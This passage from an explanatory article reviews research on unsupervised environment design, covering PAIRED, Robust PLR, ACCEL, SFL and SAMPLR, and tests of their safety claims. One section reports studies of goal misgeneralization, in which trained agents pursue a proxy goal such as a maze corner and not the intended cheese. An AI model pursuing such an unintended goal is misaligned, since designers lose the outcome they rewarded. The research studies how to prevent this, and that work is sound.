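Robust PLR got these results while learning from only half of its experience. In the mazes, its lead over PLR became statistically significant when it trained for 500 million steps, enough to match PLR's number of updates. On the racetracks, it was significantly better than PLR with half as many updates. This supports the theory's counterintuitive prediction that training on less data can help. Both versions of PLR also took well under 250 million steps to surpass the results that PAIRED reached in 2020 after 3 billion.

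The successful maze agents had learned something close to the right-hand rule, in which a walker keeps one hand on the wall. On the racetracks, Robust PLR also tended to have the best minimum return over ten attempts at a track, which is closer than an average to the worst-case performance the theory addresses. AttentionAgent, an earlier and more elaborate driver, averaged 477 after 8.2 billion training steps, though that figure comes from a single trained copy.

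PAIRED collapsed on the racetracks because of how it estimated regret. The adversary found simple tracks on which the antagonist happened to drive better than the protagonist. The protagonist should then have caught up, forcing the adversary to look for harder tracks. But the protagonist never caught up, so the adversary kept earning reward from easy tracks, and the tracks became simpler as training continued. By the end, the protagonist could no longer drive even the basic tracks of the original game.

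REPAIRED adds replay to PAIRED. Each student keeps its own store of high-regret levels and trains only on those, while the adversary's new levels are used only for scoring. This raised the average from 19 to 293, but random tracks still did better at 341. REPAIRED and Robust PLR have the same guarantee at equilibrium, so the guarantee could not be used to predict which would work. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may be a poor way to train the adversary.

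### ACCEL and the comparison with POET

Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in the paper that CHAI publicized, addressed Robust PLR's dependence on its random generator by editing levels that had already proved useful. After filling a store with some initial levels, ACCEL repeats this loop:

1. In 10–20% of rounds, it samples a new level, usually a very simple one such as an empty room. The student plays the level without learning from it, and ACCEL stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough.
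2. In the other rounds, it picks a stored level with high estimated regret and trains the student on it.
3. It makes a few random edits to that level. In a maze, it adds or removes walls or moves the goal.
4. The student plays the edited level without learning from it. ACCEL then scores both versions and keeps those with high enough estimated regret.

Dozens of edits can turn an empty room into a difficult maze, with the student finding each version challenging at the time. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes regret only slightly. To test whether editing mattered, Parker-Holder and colleagues replaced the edits with an equal number of new random levels, and the average success rate on 11 test mazes fell from 79% to 58%. A trained editor reached 74%, no improvement over random edits.

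With longer training, ACCEL averaged 90% on a set of 12 test mazes, against 71% for Robust PLR and 62% for random levels. The researchers then moved the same agents from 15×15 mazes to 51×51 ones. ACCEL's agents solved 53% and Robust PLR's 25%, while the other methods failed. Successful agents roughly followed a wall, this time on the left, which works in mazes of any size if the walls are connected and the agent has enough time. At 101×101, ACCEL's success rate dropped to 8% and Robust PLR's to 4%.

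Their second main test was a simulated two-legged robot walking over stumps, pits, stairs and rough ground. ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times Robust PLR's score, while PAIRED and minimax training averaged about zero. Part of the gain came from starting on easy terrain. When ACCEL's starting levels covered the full range of difficulty, its average return fell from 203 to 141, compared with 103 for Robust PLR. In the mazes, the starting point made almost no difference. The researchers acknowledge that a designer may not always know what an easy level looks like.

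The hardest test combined high stumps, wide pits and very rough ground. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 12% of attempts, Robust PLR's in 1%, and those of an older curriculum method, ALP-GMM, in 2%. ACCEL was also weak in a small grid where touching a lava tile ends the episode. It did best on randomly generated grids but averaged only 0.05 out of about 1 on a layout a person had designed.

The walking task came from POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), a 2019 method that evolves a population of terrains together with a population of agents. POET keeps a terrain only if an agent's return on it falls within a hand-set range, and it gives novel terrains a bonus. Each agent becomes a specialist in its own terrain. ACCEL trains one generalist without either the range or the bonus, yet a growing share of ACCEL's stored levels were extremely challenging by POET's measure of difficulty.

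ACCEL's agents did much worse than POET's specialists on the terrains those specialists had solved. On six of POET's hardest terrains, the ACCEL agents' average success rates ranged from 0% to 12%, and nine of ten agents solved at least one terrain at least once in 100 attempts. The test was harder for ACCEL's agents in one respect, because they faced a new random version of the terrain on every attempt, whereas each POET specialist had solved a single fixed version.

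ACCEL's clearest advantage is that it trains in far fewer steps than POET, but the paper is inconsistent about how many fewer. ACCEL's share of POET's steps is under 0.05% in the introduction and under 0.5% in the results section. Only the results section includes a step count, 2.07 billion for ACCEL, which implies more than 400 billion for POET. "Under 0.5%" is the safer figure because it is true if either of them is.

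### Repairing the learned adversary

By 2022 the best methods no longer trained an adversary to build levels. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) went back to PAIRED to find out what had gone wrong, in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*. An adversary gets no reward until it has finished a level, and the students whose performance determines that reward keep changing. The researchers concentrated on two consequences: the adversary often settled too early on a narrow range of levels, which they call entropy collapse, and the protagonist could fall behind the antagonist and never recover, as it had on the racetracks.

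They addressed the first problem by giving all three learners an entropy bonus, which rewards varied choices. They addressed the second by training the protagonist to imitate the antagonist and, in some versions, the antagonist to imitate the protagonist. The maze columns below give average success rates on 12 test mazes.

| Method | Formula One tracks | Mazes, 25 walls | Mazes, 0–60 walls |
|---|---|---|---|
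| PAIRED | 26 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| One-way imitation | 129 | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| Two-way imitation | 220 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 641 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Strongest earlier method tested | 531 (Robust PLR) | 0.64 (Robust PLR) | 0.61 (ACCEL) |

The average Formula One scores for PAIRED and Robust PLR differ slightly from those in the 2021 paper, although the results for each track are the same. The newer averages are correct.

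The entropy bonus accounted for most of the improvement. Jiang and colleagues had left it at zero for PAIRED in 2021, which explains much of PAIRED's poor record in their tests and makes those failures weaker evidence against learned adversaries than they had seemed. Adding two-way imitation to the bonus produced the best racing result of any method but lowered the scores in both kinds of maze. The best combination was different in every column, and the researchers tuned the settings separately for each environment, so a developer with a new task would have to search again.

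Another version of PAIRED used ACCEL's random editor in place of the adversary but still estimated regret from two students. It averaged 0.50 in the mazes with 0–60 walls, compared with ACCEL's 0.61. The results varied widely between runs, but they don't suggest that a second student provides a better estimate of regret than positive value loss does.

ACCEL's success rate of 0.61 is far below the 0.90 reported in its own paper on the same 12 mazes. Mediratta and colleagues point out that the original evaluation ran episodes in parallel and counted the first ones to finish, which inflates the success rate because an agent that reaches the goal finishes early, while one that is lost uses up all its time. They ran episodes one after another instead. Their training settings also differed slightly, so the evaluation method may not explain the whole gap. ACCEL's lead over Robust PLR is probably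 more reliable than the absolute success rates, since both methods went through the same procedure.

### Do the estimates measure regret?

Robust PLR and ACCEL select levels by estimated regret, and their success encouraged the belief that the estimates were sound. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested this belief in JaxNav, a simulation of a wheeled robot that navigates by laser range readings. They took the best agent that PLR had trained using maximum Monte Carlo and collected 2,500 random levels, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. If a level is solvable and only success counts, regret is the agent's failure rate, so a good estimate should fall as the success rate rises.

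Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly instead, and showed no relationship with learnability (success rate times failure rate). Positive value loss was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that levels the agent had already mastered often scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function is the cause, since both estimates depend on the robot's predictions of its returns, which are poor, and it sees little of its surroundings. The analysis covers one agent in one environment, so the estimates may be better elsewhere.

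Another experiment suggests that regret itself is a good target. The researchers removed every unsolvable level, then trained agents on levels chosen by actual failure rate. These agents matched the best method in the study. When the unsolvable levels stayed in, as they usually would in practice, the same rule did badly because it favored impossible levels, which agents always fail.

Their practical alternative, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), does not estimate regret. At regular intervals it runs the current agent on random levels, typically 5,000, and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. Learnability is zero in a solvable level that the agent never solves, although regret is high, so SFL also loses the link to the minimax regret guarantee.

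A handful of mazes designed by people is an arbitrary sample and gives little information about worst-case performance, so Rutherford and colleagues also changed the test. They drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on each, picked out the levels where that agent did worst, and measured its success on them again. SFL beat Robust PLR and ACCEL on these worst levels in both JaxNav and the standard mazes. The methods had similar average success over all the JaxNav levels, and most were about equal on mazes designed by people, so the older tests had largely missed differences in the kind of robustness that UED is meant to produce. With four robots navigating at once, SFL beat training on random levels, but PLR and ACCEL did not.

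SFL outperformed PLR and ACCEL on the navigation tasks in that study, but these results do not show that it is the best method overall. The comparison left out the repaired versions of PAIRED. SFL also needs tasks with a clear success or failure and no random events, and a simulator fast enough for thousands of extra runs, so it does not apply directly to the racing and walking tasks. In 2026, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* continued the search for better regret estimates.

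## Later tests of the safety claim

High scores on unfamiliar mazes and racetracks show that an agent can navigate them. Its safety also depends on factors those scores don't measure, including hazards that could never appear in its training.

### Hazards outside the parameters

In the 2021 racing task, the teacher could create tracks with any number of difficult bends, but it had no parameter for making the road slippery. An agent with zero regret on every track the teacher could create would still have had no practice on ice, and the minimax regret guarantee would not have covered icy roads.

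Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022) closed this gap in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* by adding black ice to the same task. Any piece of the track could have zero friction, which made braking and accelerating impossible there, and the agent could not see the ice. But the researchers had to think of ice in advance, a limit already acknowledged in the Robust PLR paper. The 2022 paper makes this limit a formal assumption: training must give some probability to every setting that can occur in deployment.

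### Chance events the agent cannot see

Once ice is a parameter, the teacher also controls how common it is, and this can distort what the agent expects. Suppose an agent must bet on a hidden coin. A correct bet on heads pays 3, a correct bet on tails pays 10, and a wrong bet pays nothing. In deployment the coin lands heads 70% of the time, so betting heads earns $0.7\times3=2.1$ on average, betting tails earns $0.3\times10=3$, and the agent should bet tails. But if the coin lands heads 80% of the time in training, heads earns 2.4 there and tails earns 2, so the agent learns to bet heads and earns 2.1 instead of 3 in deployment. Its training scores don't show the problem, because heads was the better bet in training.

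A regret-maximizing teacher has an incentive to bias the coin. An agent that always bets tails has a regret of 3 when the coin lands heads, so the teacher supplies heads. If the agent switches to heads, its regret on tails is 10, so the teacher supplies tails. At equilibrium, the coin lands heads 10 times in 13 and the agent bets heads 3 times in 13, a policy that earns about 2.8 in deployment. This is a sensible hedge for a designer who has no idea how often the coin lands heads, but one who knows the true frequency could earn more with a different policy.

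The problem arises only with what Jiang and colleagues call aleatoric parameters, which remain uncertain however much the agent has observed. If the agent can see the coin, it will bet correctly however often each side comes up.

The simplest correction is to draw the hidden facts at their true frequency and let the teacher control everything else. This works for the coin, but on the road the agent rarely meets ice and so gets little practice at handling it. Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR (Sample-Matched PLR), which lets the teacher pick icy tracks but corrects what the agent learns from them. At each moment, a second simulator copies the car's physical state and redraws the ice, using the true frequency of ice and everything the agent has experienced so far. The agent's action plays out in this second simulator, and the agent learns from the result. The agent can then practice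 in situations it would otherwise seldom meet and still form realistic expectations about ice.

At equilibrium, SAMPLR's policy is nearly optimal, given what the agent can know, in the situations that arise on every level, including rare ones. Training at the true frequencies guarantees only that average performance is nearly optimal. But SAMPLR needs a simulator that can return to an exact state, and the true frequency or a good estimate of it. Designers may have good records of icy roads but are less likely to have them for rare disasters.

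The first experiment used the coin's payoffs. An agent crossed up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors, and then ate an apple or a banana without knowing which was correct. The apple was correct 70% of the time and gave a reward of 3, while the banana gave 10. The best policy was therefore to choose the banana, for an average reward of 3. Agents trained on random levels levelled off at about 1, and Robust PLR did worse because its curriculum kept changing which fruit was correct. When the researchers kept the apple correct 70% of the time and let Robust PLR choose the rooms, agents solved more complex layouts and learned to pick the banana.

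In the driving experiment, ice covered about 6% of the track on average in the true distribution. The researchers then tested the agents on Formula One circuits with much more ice. The table gives average returns over ten training runs.

| Ice on the test track | Random levels | Robust PLR | Robust PLR with true ice frequency | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
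| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR gave up almost nothing in ordinary conditions and did much better at 40% ice, though at 60% even its agents averaged about zero.

Robust PLR came last in every row because it showed its agents less ice than random training did. In the paper's opening example, by contrast, the curriculum has so much ice that the agent drives slowly in fair weather. Jiang and colleagues suggest that agents had higher regret on dry tracks because the possible returns there were higher. The result is awkward for the safety case because regret measures avoidable loss, so a teacher that maximizes it may show agents less of a hazard that lowers even the best driver's score.

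### Wrong goals learned from the right reward

An agent can also keep its abilities in a new environment but pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Di Langosco et al. gave the first explicit demonstrations of this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It can happen even when the reward function is correct. If the cheese in every training maze is in the top left corner, a mouse that seeks cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner earn the same reward.

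Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Dennis, asked whether UED could prevent this. They call a level "distinguishing" if a policy that is ideal for the proxy goal, such as reaching the corner, can fall short of the best true return by more than some amount $C$. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share $\alpha$ of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average training return is within $\alpha$ of the best possible.

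Ordinary training aims to maximize average return, but in practice it stops within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the maximum. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training can stop at the proxy-seeking policy. In deployment, where a larger share $\beta$ of levels may be distinguishing, the policy's shortfall exceeds $\beta C$. Suppose 1% of training levels and all deployment levels are distinguishing, and $C=0.9$. The policy then loses at most 0.01 in training but more than 0.9 in deployment. The theorem shows only that training could settle on such a policy.

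Minimax regret rules this out when the agent sees the whole level, because its guarantee holds for any mix of levels. The guarantee weakens gradually if the teacher is imperfect. At an approximate equilibrium where the teacher is within $\delta$ of the maximum regret, the policy's shortfall is at most $\varepsilon+\delta$. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mix is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax regret optimum.

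They tested the theory in three kinds of maze, all fully visible to the agent. The last column of the table shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before agents trained on random levels learned the intended goal.

| Environment | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share needed with random levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
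| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. The test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collected every key wasted time. At shares below those in the table, agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal, which confirms that they had learned the wrong goal rather than become lost.

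The researchers were partly responsible for the choice of proxy. In Cheese on a Dish, they encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's only once. When they encoded both once, even random training was fairly robust. UED still worked with the extra copies, which suggests it can overcome some bias towards the wrong goal.

UED needed far fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every version of Robust PLR and ACCEL learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version, ACCEL with exact regret, was robust in all three environments at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000. Under the paper's settings, a run of Cheese in the Corner would draw about 1.5 million new levels, so at the lowest share only about 15 would have the cheese out of the corner. ACCEL could produce many more from each of these because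 its edits moved walls and the mouse's starting point but left the cheese where it was.

UED runs took about twice as much computing time as random training, but running random training for longer did not make it as good. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of random training still protected less at the lowest shares than 200 million steps of most UED methods. Minimax training failed altogether. In Cheese in the Corner, at most of the shares tested, about 80% of the levels it stored had unreachable cheese, and its agents performed badly even on ordinary levels.

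The best results depended on exact regret, which the researchers calculated with a graph algorithm that solved each maze. A developer would rarely have this information. Their practical alternative, similar to maximum Monte Carlo, estimates regret from the best return achieved so far on the level. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random training in Keys and Chests. When there are only three chests, the mouse seldom gets a high return by luck, so the estimate understates regret on the levels that would expose the proxy. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports that existing estimates miss challenging levels and that the problem grows with the size of the environment. Its proposed estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, performs better, especially when combined with a level generator that receives more frequent feedback.

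Both UED methods also failed when no training level was distinguishing, except that ACCEL succeeded if its edits could move the cheese anywhere. As with the ice, the result depended on whether the teacher could change one parameter. The researchers also tested agents from Cheese in the Corner with the cheese in each of 122 positions in the same maze. They found blind spots, positions where an otherwise successful agent did badly.

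Two assumptions limit what the study shows about alignment. The first is that the agent sees the whole level. If it doesn't, unavoidable regret on other levels can weaken the protection, a problem that Beukman and colleagues address. The second is that the reward is correct on levels that distinguish the intended goal from the wrong one. A designer who had never imagined the cheese outside the corner might have rewarded reaching the corner. The study therefore supports UED as a remedy for learning the wrong goal from a correct reward, but not for CHAI's original problem of an incorrect reward.

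Developers may move away from regret as environments become more complex. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that exact regret is intractable in complex environments and selects levels by learnability instead. This choice could affect whether agents learn the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse heads for the corner but stumbles on the cheese once in 100 attempts. The level's learnability is $0.01\times0.99$, or about 0.01, which ranks it near the bottom. If reaching the cheese is worth 1, the best-return estimate of regret is about 0.99, which ranks the same level near the top. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say that learnability may also reduce goal misgeneralization, but that the question had not been studied.

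They also suggest training in learned simulators, which are models that generate environments or predict how the world responds to an action. Such a simulator might include hazards that nobody had listed as parameters. The agent would still need a correct reward in each environment, and the study's experiments use only hand-written mazes.

### Safer systems or earlier deployment

Even a method that overcame all these problems might do little to reduce the gravest risks. Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the PAIRED paper, took roughly that view of robustness research in general. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), he scored ten fields by how much they help prevent AI from causing harm comparable to human extinction. Out-of-distribution robustness, the study of systems whose surroundings change after training, got 1 out of 10. Preference learning,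 which is close to CHAI's main programme, also got 1, while interpretability and accountability each got 8. He called the scores entirely subjective.

He argued mainly that companies would pay for robustness research because they could not sell unreliable AI products, and that the research's main effect would be to let them deploy AI sooner. He acknowledged that robustness had been somewhat neglected in reinforcement learning. He also thought the field would help more if it considered how many AI systems and institutions interact. Facebook's funding of Robust PLR fits his prediction that companies would pay for this research.

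The conclusion about safety depends on how companies decide when to release a product. Suppose a company releases a delivery robot as soon as it fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000. Better training brings the release forward, but the released robot is no more reliable than it would have been. If the company weighs reliability against cost and speed, the released robot is somewhat more reliable. Critch thought the fixed threshold was closer to how companies behave. That may be right for failures that customers notice quickly, but a company can only hold back a product for failures it knows about.

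In the game of Go, a trained adversary exposed a weakness that a program's strong play against normal opponents had not revealed. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues, including Dennis and Russell, trained the adversary against KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The adversary led KataGo into forming a ring of stones and then captured the ring. The adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without searching ahead, and 973 out of 1,000 when KataGo's search examined 4,096 positions per move.

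This is good evidence for using adversaries as testers, the second use of UED that Dennis and colleagues proposed in 2020. The evidence for using them as trainers is weaker. KataGo's developer added positions from such attacks to its training, and the original adversary then lost all 400 games against an updated version that searched 600 positions per move. The researchers trained the adversary further, and it won again. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new adversary won 65% of its games against the December 2023 version. After the developer trained KataGo on that attack too, another adversary won 56% against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
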